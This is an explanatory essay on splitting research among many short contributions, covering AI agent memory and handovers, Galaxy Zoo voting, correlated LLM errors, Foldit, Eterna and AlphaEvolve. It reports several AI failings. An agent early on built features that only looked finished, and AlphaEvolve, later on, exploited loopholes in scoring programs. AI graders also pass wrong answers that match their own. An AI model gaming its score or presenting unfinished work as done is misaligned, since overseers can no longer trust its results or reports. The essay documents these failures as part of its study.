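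Work can continue in two ways once the context window is nearly full. In compaction, the system replaces earlier parts of the session with a summary and the same session goes on. In a reset, a new session starts from a written handover. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it neared its estimated context limit. Compaction did not fix this, so resets became essential. The next model, Opus 4.5, largely stopped doing this, and Anthropic's engineer dropped the resets. Opus 4.6 then worked for over two hours on a music program without dividing the job into separate features. The whole run took about four hours and cost $124. A separate checking agent still found parts that only looked finished, including a record button that recorded nothing.

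Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* concludes that harnesses are built around a model's weaknesses and go out of date as models improve. Short, fresh sessions with written handovers were good enough to build substantial software even with an older model, but developers abandoned them as soon as longer sessions worked, because resets add cost and complexity. The evidence is also mostly about building web applications. BestHub's *How Effective Harnesses Keep Long‑Running AI Agents Productive* lists scientific research among the areas to which the method had yet to be extended.

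A year later, Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) measured what notes contribute. On a test in which agents answer a series of database questions, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.838 when it could keep notes and 0.655 when it could not, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 研究称 Claude AI 智能体可以靠“做梦”变得更聪明*. The smaller Sonnet 5.5 gained about as much, scoring 0.833 with notes and 0.644 without.

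More notes are not necessarily better. Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic let two models play the video game *Pokémon Red* for about 10,000 steps each, with a folder for notes. The older model, Sonnet 3.7, wrote 413 files with nearly a million characters and won one of the badges that mark progress in the game. At one point it spent 17 steps in a row creating and deleting files. Fable 5, released in 2026, wrote ten files with about 43,000 characters and won four badges. It recorded strategies and rules it had worked out, and left out things it could read off the screen at any time, such as its money. But Fable 5 is a far stronger model, and probably would have won more badges whatever notes it kept. Thomas points out in *Claude tournait en rond dans Pokémon* that this was one game per model,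 described by the company that made them.

### Where fast reading helps and where it doesn't

Reading the ten-page document used up a relay player's whole turn, but a language model can read it in seconds. Ten pages are perhaps 7,000 tokens, less than 4% of a 200,000-token context window, so reading time is negligible at the scale of the relay experiment. An agent that can run the program also has a much better chance of finding a one-line bug in a session than a person with a few spare minutes.

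The same model applies at a larger scale if L is the size of the window and r the size of the record, both in tokens. If every session adds ten pages of notes and nobody tidies them, the record fills a 200,000-token window after about 29 sessions. Performance may suffer before then. Anthropic says that models remain capable with long inputs but gradually become less precise at finding information and at reasoning across long stretches of text. The database company MongoDB reports a study by Chroma, another database company, in which all eighteen models got worse as the input grew. Performance held up for a while and then dropped, and models sold with a 200,000-token window became unreliable well before it was full. The two accounts differ on the shape of the decline, but under either one, an agent shouldn't read everything just because it fits in the window.

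Some records are too large for an agent to read in full. In another of Anthropic's tests, agents answered 25 questions about some 350,000 company documents. These came to about 420 million tokens, or 420 times what fits in a million-token window, according to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构*. The agents instead built up a wiki of linked notes in a tidying process that Anthropic calls dreaming. IT之家 reports that the share of grading criteria the answers met rose from 13% to 48% when the process covered 128 past sessions instead of 2. Agents that combined the wiki with a search tool reached 61%, compared with 53% or 54%, depending on the report, for search alone. The wiki alone therefore seems to have done slightly worse than searching the original documents. *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026) notes that the wiki brought no clear gain on a task that agents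 could mostly solve by finding one document.

Speed also doesn't help a reader judge whether a note is true. In one *Pokémon* run, Claude's notes put a building on the east side of a mountain when it was on the west. Each time Claude left the building, it acted as if it had already crossed the mountain, and it fell off the same ledge three times. Then it walked back to the previous town and never reached the next city. Anthropic ran the tidying process on the same notes. The model compared them with the word-for-word log of the session and corrected the entry. Qubit reports that it then reached the city in just under 2,000 steps.

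A relay player who spent a turn tidying the notes could not have done this reliably, because the player had only the notes and a few minutes. Anthropic's process can check the notes against the full log. The version it offered to customers in May 2026 reads the existing notes and up to 100 past sessions, removes duplicates and outdated entries, and writes a new set. It leaves the original notes intact, according to The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn*, so a bad rewrite need not destroy anything.

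Facts that change over time cause similar trouble. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) reports an outside study in which agents with a memory they could only add to scored 0.21 after the facts changed, while agents with no memory scored 0.31. It also cites a survey of 435 papers, which found that the field has focused more on storing and retrieving information than on correcting or discarding it. In research, the entries most likely to become outdated are conclusions that a later experiment overturns. A session that reads only the summary cannot tell that this has happened unless someone has kept the data and recorded which conclusions depend on it.

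## Combining many independent judgements

A Galaxy Zoo volunteer needs no notes from anyone else, so nothing can get lost in a handover. But any single classification may be wrong, and to check them all the astronomers would have to look at every picture, which is the work they wanted help with. The usual remedy, called redundancy, is to give the same task to several contributors and combine their answers. How much this helps depends on whether the contributors make the same mistakes.

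### From clicks to a catalogue

Astronomers use a galaxy's shape as a clue to its history. By 2007 the Sloan Digital Sky Survey had photographed about a quarter of the sky, but the largest attempt to sort its galaxies by eye had covered only about 5% of them. Many studies used colour instead of shape, since spiral galaxies tend to be bluer than elliptical ones, which look like smooth blobs. But sorting by colour misclassifies red spirals and blue ellipticals.

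*Galaxy Zoo* (Lintott, Schawinski and colleagues, 2008) describes a website where members of the public classified galaxies. Visitors read a short tutorial and could continue if they correctly classified more than 11 of 15 sample galaxies. The site then showed them one randomly chosen galaxy at a time, with six buttons: elliptical, clockwise spiral, anticlockwise spiral, other spiral (for instance, one seen edge-on), merger of two galaxies, and star or don't know. More than 100,000 people made over 40 million classifications of 893,212 objects, and each object received about 38 on average.

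The team first threw out the clicks of 36 users who had classified the same galaxies over and over, perhaps with an automated script. For everyone else, only the first click on each galaxy counted. Each volunteer started with a weight of 1, and a program worked out how much support each answer had for each galaxy. A volunteer's new weight was the average support for the answers they had chosen. The program recalculated the support with these weights and repeated both steps until the numbers settled.

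Lintott and colleagues warned that this weighting method rewards agreement with the majority, which can be wrong. The weights rarely changed a galaxy's classification, but they did add galaxies to the team's "clean" sample, in which at least 80% of the weighted vote agreed on each galaxy. The sample had 219,326 ellipticals with weights and 184,743 without.

On galaxies where the volunteers largely agreed with one another, they also agreed well with professional astronomers. Of those that one expert catalogue listed as elliptical, the volunteers called more than 99.9% elliptical. They also called 1,676 galaxies elliptical that the experts had left out, about 13% of the volunteers' total. Many of these probably had a visible disc, which the instructions had not mentioned. In a comparison with a catalogue of spirals, the volunteers and the professional disagreed about the direction of the arms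 in only ten cases, and on a second look the professional was wrong in all ten. These comparisons leave out the harder galaxies, on which the volunteers were more divided.

Lintott, Schawinski and colleagues (2010), in *Galaxy Zoo 1*, estimated what happens at different levels of agreement:

| Share of the vote needed | Galaxies put in the wrong class | Galaxies left without a class |
|---|---|---|
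| 50% | 19% | 0% |
| 60% | 10% | 33% |
| 80% | 3% | 60% |
| 95% | 0% | 88% |

These wrong classifications are mostly spirals that look elliptical. When a spiral is small, faint or far away, its arms don't show up in the picture, so nearly everyone may agree on the wrong answer, and more votes cannot correct it. The astronomers assumed that galaxies of a given size and brightness come in the same mix of shapes at every distance in the survey. They compared distant galaxies with nearby ones, whose arms are easier to see, to adjust the vote shares.

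Volunteers also clicked "anticlockwise" too often. The team found this by showing mirror images of some galaxies, since a real excess of anticlockwise spirals would have become an excess of clockwise ones in the mirrored images. The test made volunteers more careful, and they classified fewer galaxies as spirals, so the team kept these votes out of the main catalogue. Detecting and correcting such shared errors took people who understood the survey as a whole.

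No single threshold suited every purpose. In a study of mergers, all galaxies with at least 40% of the vote for "merger" were real mergers, but an 80% threshold would have excluded most of them. The published catalogue therefore gives the share of votes for each answer so that users can set their own thresholds.

According to *The Eighth Data Release of the Sloan Digital Sky Survey* (2011), the survey added Galaxy Zoo's classifications to its official database. A second round asked volunteers about finer features. *Galaxy Zoo 2* (Willett, Lintott and colleagues, 2013) reported more than 16 million classifications of 304,122 galaxies from that round. The project grew into Zooniverse, a website that hosts citizen science in many fields.

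### What the buttons could not record

Some of Galaxy Zoo's best-known discoveries came from volunteers noticing unusual objects, not from the votes. One volunteer, Hanny van Arkel, noticed a strange glowing cloud next to the spiral galaxy IC 2497. It became known as Hanny's Voorwerp (Dutch for "object"). Volunteers also drew attention to the "peas", an unusual class of small galaxies that look green in the survey's images.

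None of the six buttons could record that something was strange, so even if every volunteer had noticed the cloud, the vote would only have given the shape of the galaxy. Someone had to tell the astronomers, and they had to decide that it was worth pursuing. As Lintott and colleagues describe, professional astronomers then studied the cloud in several follow-up projects, and other teams worked out the properties of the peas. Volunteers noticed these objects in seconds, but finding out what they were took ordinary research by people who stayed with the problem.

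### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each of n voters is right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that exactly k of them are right is

C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. If n is odd, the majority is right whenever more than half the voters are, so we add up the chances for every such k. With five voters who are each right 80% of the time, the cases are:

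- all five right: 0.8⁵ = 32.77%
- exactly four right: 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 40.96%
- exactly three right: 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 20.48%

The majority is therefore right 94.2% of the time.

Suppose that on half the items all the voters give the same answer, perhaps because the picture misleads everyone in the same way. On those items five voters are right 80% of the time, the same as one voter. On the other half they are still right 94.2% of the time, so overall they are right about 87% of the time. However many people vote, accuracy stays at 80% on the first half and can only approach 100% on the second, so overall accuracy can never rise above 90%.

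| Voters | Accuracy if all errors are independent | Accuracy if voters answer alike on half the items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 84.8% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 87.1% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 89.0% |
| 15 | 99.6% | 89.8% |
| No limit | 100% | 90% |

An average accuracy of 80% can also include items on which most voters are wrong. If each voter has only a 40% chance of being right on an item, a majority of five is right 32% of the time and a majority of 101 only about 2% of the time. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) proves this in general for questions with any number of answers. Extra independent votes lead to the right answer only if voters are more likely to choose it than any other single answer.

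The same paper gives a formula for numerical estimates that people average instead of voting on. If the errors of any two estimates have correlation ρ, then N estimates are worth N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, 38 estimates are worth about 4.5 independent ones, and no number of estimates is worth more than five. Averaging doesn't reduce an error that everyone makes in the same direction.

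### FlyWire: correcting a machine's first pass

People did all the sorting in the first Galaxy Zoo, but in brain mapping a machine has usually made the first pass. Eyewire is an online game whose players help trace nerve cells through microscope images, including some of the mouse retina. Some of its best players later joined FlyWire, a project to map every neuron in the brain of an adult fruit fly.

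*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) presents the finished map, which has 139,255 neurons. A neural network divided the images into cells, but it sometimes split one neuron into several pieces or joined pieces of different neurons. People corrected these mistakes in 3,013,513 edits, which took an average of 79 seconds each. The researchers estimate the labour at roughly 33 person-years. An earlier map of part of a fly's brain took 50 person-years of correction.

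Hundreds of scientists and proofreaders from more than 50 laboratories joined the project, and more than 200 people made over 100 edits each. At first, fly researchers mostly corrected the neurons they wanted to study. Later, paid teams at Princeton and Cambridge, which included staff from two companies, corrected most of the remaining neurons, with some help from volunteers. The project had invited the top 100 Eyewire players to take part. The volunteers also wrote a visual guide to cell types and built add-on software. Professional proofreaders practised on more than 200 cells on average before they could edit the real map, whereas a Galaxy Zoo volunteer had to classify only 15 sample galaxies.

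FlyWire's proofreaders edited a shared map, so each person could see earlier corrections and build on them. This differs from having 38 people correct each neuron independently. To check the quality, experts proofread 826 randomly chosen neurons again. These were mixed with neurons that looked suspicious, so that the experts wouldn't know which ones measured overall quality. The versions from before this check scored 99.2% by volume against the corrected ones. The check would miss mistakes made in both rounds of proofreading.

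The coordinators also had to decide when to stop. The finished map connects only 44.7% of the receiving ends of synapses (the junctions between neurons) to a corrected neuron, because most receiving ends lie on tiny twigs. Raising that to 50% would have meant checking more than 700,000 further fragments. Even with just one edit of average duration per fragment, this would have taken nearly eight more person-years. The team judged that the map already contained nearly all the large connections and left the twigs for better software.

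A separate program predicted from the image of each synapse in the map which chemical it releases, and it was right 87% of the time. Neurons were assumed to release the same chemical at all their synapses, so the predictions for each neuron's synapses were combined by majority vote. If the errors were independent, eleven votes would make the result right more than 99.8% of the time, and a neuron has nearly 900 outgoing synapses on average. But the vote was right for only 94% of neurons, probably because the program misread many synapses of the same neuron in the same way.

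### Whether AI models make the same mistakes

AI episodes are easy to repeat, so a developer could ask a hundred of them the same question. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined how independently different models answer questions. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions from another. For each pair of models, they counted how often both picked the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

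On the second leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. On the first leaderboard, where most questions had more options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for guessing. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A research project that uses the best available models to check one another may therefore get checks that are less independent than weaker models would provide.

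Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, and their errors are independent. Both are then wrong on 4% of questions. If they choose among the wrong options at random, about 2.0% of the answers they agree on are wrong. If they choose the same wrong option 60% of the time when both are wrong, as on the second leaderboard, this rises to 3.6%. The real figure is probably higher, because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others.

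Some of the agreement among models may come from the tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that all 37 models in one comparison failed the same 160 of some 12,000 questions. On one of these, every model chose the same "wrong" answer, and on six more, 36 of the 37 did. The paper attributes such agreement to flaws in the test. When many models agree on an answer that the official key rejects, the key may be worth checking.

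Kim and colleagues' figure leaves out how often two models are wrong at the same time. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that includes this. For each of a set of difficult science questions, it pairs each of one model's five answers with each of the other's five, which makes 25 pairs. The measure is the share of pairs with the same wrong answer, out of all pairs in which at least one answer is wrong. Suppose one model gives a certain wrong answer three times out of five and the right answer twice, while the other gives that wrong answer every time. All 25 pairs contain a wrong answer, and in 15 of them both models give the same wrong answer, so the score is 0.6. Kim and colleagues' measure would give 100% agreement, because the two models' answers match whenever both are wrong.

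Shared errors also affect checking. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade another's, the grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. The overrating was often greater when both models came from the same company. If one AI episode does research and another decides whether to accept it, the second may miss the errors that a human coordinator most needs it to catch.

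Repeated runs of a single model are independent in the narrow sense that no run can see the others, but they all have the same chance of being wrong on a given question. If a model tends to misunderstand something, running it again will usually produce the same misunderstanding. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues likewise found that repeated calls produced similar story ideas.

### A million steps without an error

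*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested voting among copies of one model on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. Each move depends on the ones before it, and a model that made one mistake in every thousand moves would have practically no chance of finishing without an error.

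Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call to gpt-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model. Each call received the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It returned the next move and the resulting position, and both went to the next call. The position of 20 disks fits in a few lines, so each call could pass it on in full.

The calls voted on every move. The system kept asking for answers until one of them was k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, the right one wins with probability

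pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

With p = 0.8 and k = 3, the rule is right 98.5% of the time and uses about 4.8 votes per decision on average. A fixed panel of five such voters would be right only 94.2% of the time. The rule does better with slightly fewer votes because it collects more answers only when the voters disagree.

The team chose a required lead of k = 3. With one mistake per thousand answers, the formula gives a 99.9% chance of completing all the moves. With one mistake per hundred, the chance falls to about 34%, but raising k to 4 brings it back to about 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks don't need many more votes per step than shorter ones.

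The total cost is roughly c × s × k / (2p − 1), where c is the cost of one call and s is the number of steps. With three votes for each move, the task took more than three million calls, and few moves needed many more than three votes. The team estimated that the cheapest suitable commercial model for the whole task had neither the lowest price per word nor the fewest errors. More advanced models would have cost thousands of dollars more.

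Giving each call a longer stretch of work would have taken much more computation. If a model gets one move in a hundred wrong, only about one call in 23,000 gets a thousand moves in a row right. The system would have to run a huge number of failed attempts before enough correct ones agreed.

The system made no errors in the whole solution, but the copies' errors were not quite independent. In an early test, two runs over the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves had no errors in common, but this sample was only about 1% of the task and could easily have missed a few difficult moves. If errors had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two moves in the full task. The researchers found many more such moves when they accepted very long answers and tried to repair badly formatted ones, and considerably fewer when they discarded these answers. A few moves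 still had unusually high error rates for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting.

Research differs from this task in several ways. The strategy was in every prompt, so no call had to work out what to do. Meyerson and colleagues say that they tested only the execution of a plan, not the insight needed to form one. They also knew the right answer to every step in advance, and they acknowledge that an ordinary computer program could solve the whole puzzle. Knowing the answers let them measure the error rate on a sample, choose a model and set k before paying for the full run. A researcher who doesn't know the answer cannot measure p in this way, so cannot tell how many votes are enough or whether voting helps at all.

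Voting was also easy because two calls that chose the same move gave identical answers. Two proposals for an experiment, however, might express the same idea in different words or differ in a detail that turns out to matter, so someone or something would have to decide which proposals count as the same before counting votes. In research, the number of steps is also not known in advance, and the right answer to some questions may not be the one a model is most likely to give.

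Meyerson and colleagues suggest that small steps could make AI systems safer, because people can limit what each call sees and does, and separate calls would be less able to work together on something harmful. They leave open whether some important problems can't be broken down this far. In preliminary experiments, they had some calls propose ways to split a problem and others vote on the proposals. They report promising results on multiplying large numbers, a task people have long known how to divide.

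## Searching for solutions under an automatic score

Voting requires several answers to the same question. If a program can measure how good an answer is, one answer is enough to start with, and others can try to improve it. The delivery company that wants a short route through 500 towns could publish the best route so far and let anyone alter it. Someone copies the route, swaps two towns and sends in the result. The score is the acceptance test, so if the new route is shorter, it becomes the one that others copy.

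Copying other contributors' routes greatly reduces the number of attempts needed to find a good one. Suppose a good route needs ten separate improvements, and each attempt has a one-in-ten chance of finding the next one. Contributors who build on each other's routes need about 100 attempts on average. Someone who starts from the original route each time, and learns the score only at the end, has to find all ten improvements in a single attempt, which happens about once in ten billion attempts.

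Handover also takes little effort, because the next contributor needs only the route and its length, whereas one player in Ought's relay read ten pages of notes. But someone has to choose a score that measures the project's real goal. A search that accepts only improvements can also get stuck on a route that no small change makes shorter, even when a very different route would be much shorter.

### Foldit and the Rosetta program

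A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, normally the one with the lowest energy. David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington uses a program called Rosetta, which estimates the energy of a proposed shape and searches for shapes with lower energy. Its estimates are almost always lower for the true shape than for wrong ones. The true shape was hard to find because even a small protein can bend in roughly a thousand independent ways.

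Foldit, an online game, lets the public do this search. Players pull a protein into new shapes on the screen, tie parts of it together with "rubber bands" and run simplified Rosetta routines called "shake" and "wiggle". The lower the energy that Rosetta calculates, the higher the score. Players compete on a leaderboard, alone or in groups whose members can share unfinished solutions. Few of the top players worked in biochemistry.

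In 2010 the Foldit team compared players with one of Rosetta's automatic routines on ten proteins whose shapes were not yet public. The players did better on five and about equally well on three. Rosetta came closer on the other two, but its answers were still basically wrong. Ten proteins is a small sample. Players had trouble starting from a fully stretched-out chain and did best at repairing partly correct models.

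The clearest difference came in a puzzle where two neighbouring strands of the protein had changed places. To swap them back, a player had to pull much of the structure apart, which made the score worse for a while. The top player did this and reached a shape very close to the true one within about two hours. Around 8% of players managed the swap. Rosetta had generated some partly swapped shapes but discarded them because their energy was too high.

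A few hours of work by a practised Foldit player is a much larger contribution than a click on a galaxy, so Foldit is weak evidence of what people can do in ten minutes. The players also had help from the scientists, who supplied the energy function and the tools, chose the proteins, and kept revising the game after watching what good players did.

### The monkey virus protease

Foldit's best-known result concerns the protease of the Mason-Pfizer monkey virus, which causes an AIDS-like disease in macaques. This enzyme cuts the virus's proteins to size. Crystallographers work out a protein's shape by firing X-rays at a crystal of it, but the measurements lack some of the information they need. They can often fill the gap with a model that is already fairly close to the right shape.

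Gilski, Kazmierczyk and colleagues (2011) report in *High-resolution structure of a retroviral protease folded as a monomer* that this failed with all the available programs and all the known structures of related proteases. A model from another technique, nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), also failed. On 17 December 2010, Foldit (2010) posted the problem as a puzzle and gave players ten NMR models to start from and three weeks to work on it.

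The players produced more than a million models, one of which was close enough for the scientists' software to find a plausible structure. *Crystal structure of a monomeric retroviral protease* (Khatib, DiMaio and colleagues, 2011) reported the result and listed two groups of players as co-authors.

The players used the game's score as a guide, but the scientists judged the models against X-ray data. This is a much stronger test, because the data came from the crystal and did not depend on Rosetta's estimates of energy. Before the puzzle, the scientists had altered and purified the protein, grown the crystals and measured them at a synchrotron in Hamburg. Afterwards they rebuilt and refined the structure until the R factor, which measures its mismatch with the data, fell from 27% to 17%.

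They also had to work out what the structure meant. Retroviral proteases, including HIV's, normally work in pairs, but the structure showed that this one was stable on its own. Gilski and colleagues took this as support for designing drugs that stop the pairs from forming, an approach that had not yet succeeded.

### Recipes that players copied and changed

From June 2009, Foldit players could also save a sequence of moves as a "recipe", run it on any protein, and publish it for others to copy and modify. *Algorithm discovery by protein folding game players* (Khatib, Cooper and colleagues, 2011) analysed three and a half months of 2010, in which 721 players ran 5,488 different recipes a total of 158,682 times.

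Players ran the most popular recipe, Blue Fuse, 24,273 times. It began as another player's recipe, Acid Tweeker. Blue Fuse repeatedly weakens and restores the force that keeps atoms apart, so the protein squeezes together and relaxes. This can move it out of a shape that small adjustments would not improve. Recipes like this seem to have spread mainly by word of mouth, as players tested a recipe, recommended it to each other and considered its author's reputation.

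During the same period, Baker's group developed a very similar method, Fast Relax, but had not published it. On 6,758 models of 62 proteins, Blue Fuse found lower energies in less time than Classic Relax, the method Rosetta had used since 2002, and Fast Relax did better than both. When the researchers rewrote Fast Relax using only the simplified tools available to players, Blue Fuse did better in runs under 200 seconds. Players typically ran it for about two minutes.

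Khatib and colleagues found no recipe that could produce a top model without a person. Many recipes were useful only at one stage of a puzzle, or needed the player to choose which part of the protein to rebuild. Players delegated the routine steps but kept control of the overall plan, so even here someone worked on each puzzle long enough to know what to do next.

### Designing new proteins

Designing a protein reverses the problem of predicting its shape, because the player invents a shape and then looks for a sequence of amino acids that will fold into it. In *De novo protein design by citizen scientists*, Koepnick, Flatten and colleagues (2019) gave players a stretched-out chain of 60 to 100 amino acids and seven days to turn it into a compact protein with as low an energy as possible.

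At first, most of the top-scoring designs were long helices with no interior. Their energy was low, but a protein also needs all its other possible shapes to have higher energy, which the score did not measure. The scientists added three rules, including one that required a buried core, and the players began to produce compact proteins. These were all bundles of helices, because other kinds of structure scored worse, so the scientists then limited helices to at most half of each design.

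The players responded with varied designs that looked as good as those of experts, but the chains in them bent at unnatural angles. Rosetta underestimated how much energy such strain costs. Its expert users had not noticed, because they usually built proteins out of pieces of natural ones, where the strain rarely occurs. The team corrected the energy function, which improved Rosetta for everyone who used it, and gave players new tools for building unstrained chains. Laboratory tests reflected the changes:

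| Designs | Number tested | Number that folded properly |
|---|---|---|
| Helix bundles, after the first three rules | 12 | 6 (50%) |
| Mixed structures, before the repair | 37 | 4 (11%) |
| Mixed structures, after the repair | 97 | 46 (47%) |

The 56 successful designs came from 36 players and included 20 different overall shapes, one of them unknown in nature. Two or more players worked together on at least 19 of the designs. Five designs were not top scorers, and the scientists would have missed them by going on score alone, but players had flagged them as favourites. Detailed structures of four of the proteins closely matched the players' models.

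Before testing the designs, the scientists also used Rosetta to predict from scratch how each sequence would fold. They rejected a design if the prediction disagreed with it or if another shape looked equally good. They then ordered synthetic genes for the remaining designs and had bacteria make the proteins.

Koepnick and colleagues think players are good at finding flaws in a score because they want a high score, whereas scientists want to solve a particular problem. Flaws also matter more in a larger search. Suppose one proposal in a thousand exploits a flaw and outscores every legitimate solution. The chance that the winner is an exploit is about 1% with ten proposals and about 95% with 3,000. A larger crowd therefore needs a better score or a separate test of the winners.

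### Eterna's laboratory rounds

Eterna (originally EteRNA), a game from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford universities, made laboratory experiments part of play. RNA, a chain similar to DNA, folds back on itself when its chemical letters pair up, and players look for a sequence that will fold into a given target shape. A program predicts the folding, but sequences from existing design programs often failed to fold as intended when scientists made the molecules.

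Every week the players voted on the designs, and scientists made and tested the top eight, as The Scientist's *Gamers Solve RNA Structures* describes. The project attracted some 37,000 people and went through dozens of rounds. The players used the results to draw up design rules. Some of these rules were new to the scientists, particularly those about what to avoid so that the RNA would not fold into a different shape.

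The researchers used machine learning to turn the best rules into a design program, EteRNABot. In a year of further tests, both the players and EteRNABot clearly beat the earlier programs. Carnegie Mellon University (2014) reported that EteRNABot was faster than people but its designs still did not match theirs. The players contributed the designs, the votes and most of the reasoning about failures. The scientists set the targets, ran the experiments and turned the rules into software.

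Because the laboratory could test only eight designs a week, most designs were never tested. Later rounds used repurposed DNA sequencers to measure thousands of designs at once. *Crowdsourced RNA design discovers diverse, reversible, efficient, self-contained molecular switches* (2022) reports that the best of the players' RNA sensors came close to the theoretical limit on performance. *Compact RNA sensors for increasingly complex functions of multiple inputs* (2025) describes challenges in which the scientists divided the design of a complicated sensor into smaller puzzles of increasing difficulty. The game gave players immediate energy estimates, which the researchers acknowledged were imperfect, and the laboratory then tested the designs.

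A similar experiment in drug design shows how much work can be left for experts. Over ten rounds, players of Foldit's drug-design mode proposed several thousand molecules designed to bind to a human protein. According to *Drugit* (2025), the researchers evaluated these by computer, an expert panel reviewed them, and chemists made and tested a selection. One molecule bound to the protein in the way its designer intended.

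### Quantum Moves and the weak comparison

In Quantum Moves, a game by physicists at Aarhus University in Denmark, players drag a simulated atom from one place to another, trying not to leave it sloshing about. Some designs of quantum computer would need such movements to be both fast and smooth. *Getting Humans to do Quantum Optimization* (2015) describes the team's hope that people would search rationally most of the time but occasionally make intuitive leaps that algorithms would not. The paper also compares players with computer algorithms, but leaves open whether players succeeded by luck, practice or some grasp of the physics.

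In 2016, Sørensen and colleagues reported in *Nature* that players succeeded where purely numerical optimisation failed. They also built new algorithms from the players' solutions. The claim attracted attention as a case of human intuition beating computers at quantum physics.

The physicist Dries Sels then reanalysed the problem in *Can math beat gamers in Quantum Moves?* (2017). He showed that a simple method, which makes small random changes and keeps the improvements, finds very good solutions in a few thousand trials. The best numerical method in the *Nature* paper had used about 740 million. He also derived solutions from theory, without any numerical search, that beat virtually all the players. The limit on speed comes almost entirely from classical physics, which might explain why people are good at the game, since anyone who has carried a full glass of water has practised something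 similar.

A further check, *Algorithms Clearly Beat Gamers at Quantum Moves. A Verification* (2019), confirmed that the simple method beat every player by a large margin. It also beat all the algorithms based on the players' solutions, in less time. A standard method that starts from random values and repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that improves the result also beat every player by a large margin. It beat the player-based algorithms too when it started from a better point, found by analysing its own earlier solutions. *Nature* later retracted the 2016 paper.

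The game's score measured the players' solutions well enough, but the claim compared players with computers, and the computer methods used were far weaker than others that were easily available. The recipe study could have gone wrong in the same way if it had compared Blue Fuse only with Classic Relax. Blue Fuse would then have looked like an advance on what scientists could do, but the comparison with Fast Relax showed that it wasn't. The protease result is safer because the crystallographers wanted the structure and had every reason to make their own programs work before asking anyone else.

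### AlphaEvolve

Language models can take the players' place in this kind of search. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, a person states a problem and supplies a program that scores solutions. A language model receives some earlier attempts, written as programs, and proposes changes to them. The system runs and scores the new programs and adds the better ones to the pool for later calls. Each call is a short episode that builds on earlier ones through the saved programs and their scores.

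One early test was to multiply matrices (tables of numbers) with as few multiplications as possible. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve matched the best known result for 38 of 54 sizes and improved on it for 14, leaving two where it fell short. For 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers, it found a method that uses 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. Saving one multiplication matters because a program can split a large matrix into blocks and use the same method on the blocks, so the saving repeats at every level.

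Mathematicians then tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. They gave it short problem statements without hints, according to *Evaluating Frontier LLMs on PhD-Level Mathematical Reasoning* (2025). They worked with it over several rounds, reviewing the programs, checking the numbers and reconstructing missing arguments.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) says that AlphaEvolve is meant for problems where the aim is to construct an object with some measurable property, such as an arrangement of points that makes a certain quantity as large as possible. An arrangement that reaches a given value proves that the maximum is at least that value. Showing that no arrangement does better requires a separate proof, and a proof assistant only accepts or rejects a proof, so it gives a search much less guidance than a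 score does.

AlphaEvolve could also improve how it searched, and it often came up with separate search methods for different phases of a problem. This is a little like how Foldit players used recipes differently in the opening and the endgame, but AlphaEvolve chose when to use its methods without needing a player.

The mathematicians ran into the same problem as Foldit's scientists. Terence Tao, who took part, wrote in 2025 that AlphaEvolve was extremely good at finding loopholes in their scoring programs. In one geometry problem, the scoring program counted distances as equal if they differed by only a tiny amount, so AlphaEvolve put many of the points in almost the same place. Tao said that designing a score the system could not exploit, for example by using exact arithmetic, took considerable human effort.

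### Short training experiments run by agents

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, published autoresearch, a system in which an AI agent tries to improve the training of a small language model. A person first writes a page of instructions about what to explore. The agent then changes the training program, trains the model for exactly five minutes and measures how well it predicts text it has not seen. The agent keeps the change if the result is better and otherwise goes back to the previous version. It runs about twelve experiments an hour, or a hundred overnight, according to adlrocha's *Auto-research*.

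Karpathy left his agent running for two days. Fortune (2026) reports that it ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that improved training. When he applied all 20 to a larger model, it trained 11% faster.

The test on the larger model is stronger evidence than the number of improvements. Training runs vary by chance, so a useless change sometimes scores well. If that happens 2% of the time, 700 useless changes would produce about 14 apparent improvements. Chance alone is unlikely to produce an 11% gain on a different model, though some of the 20 changes may still have contributed nothing.

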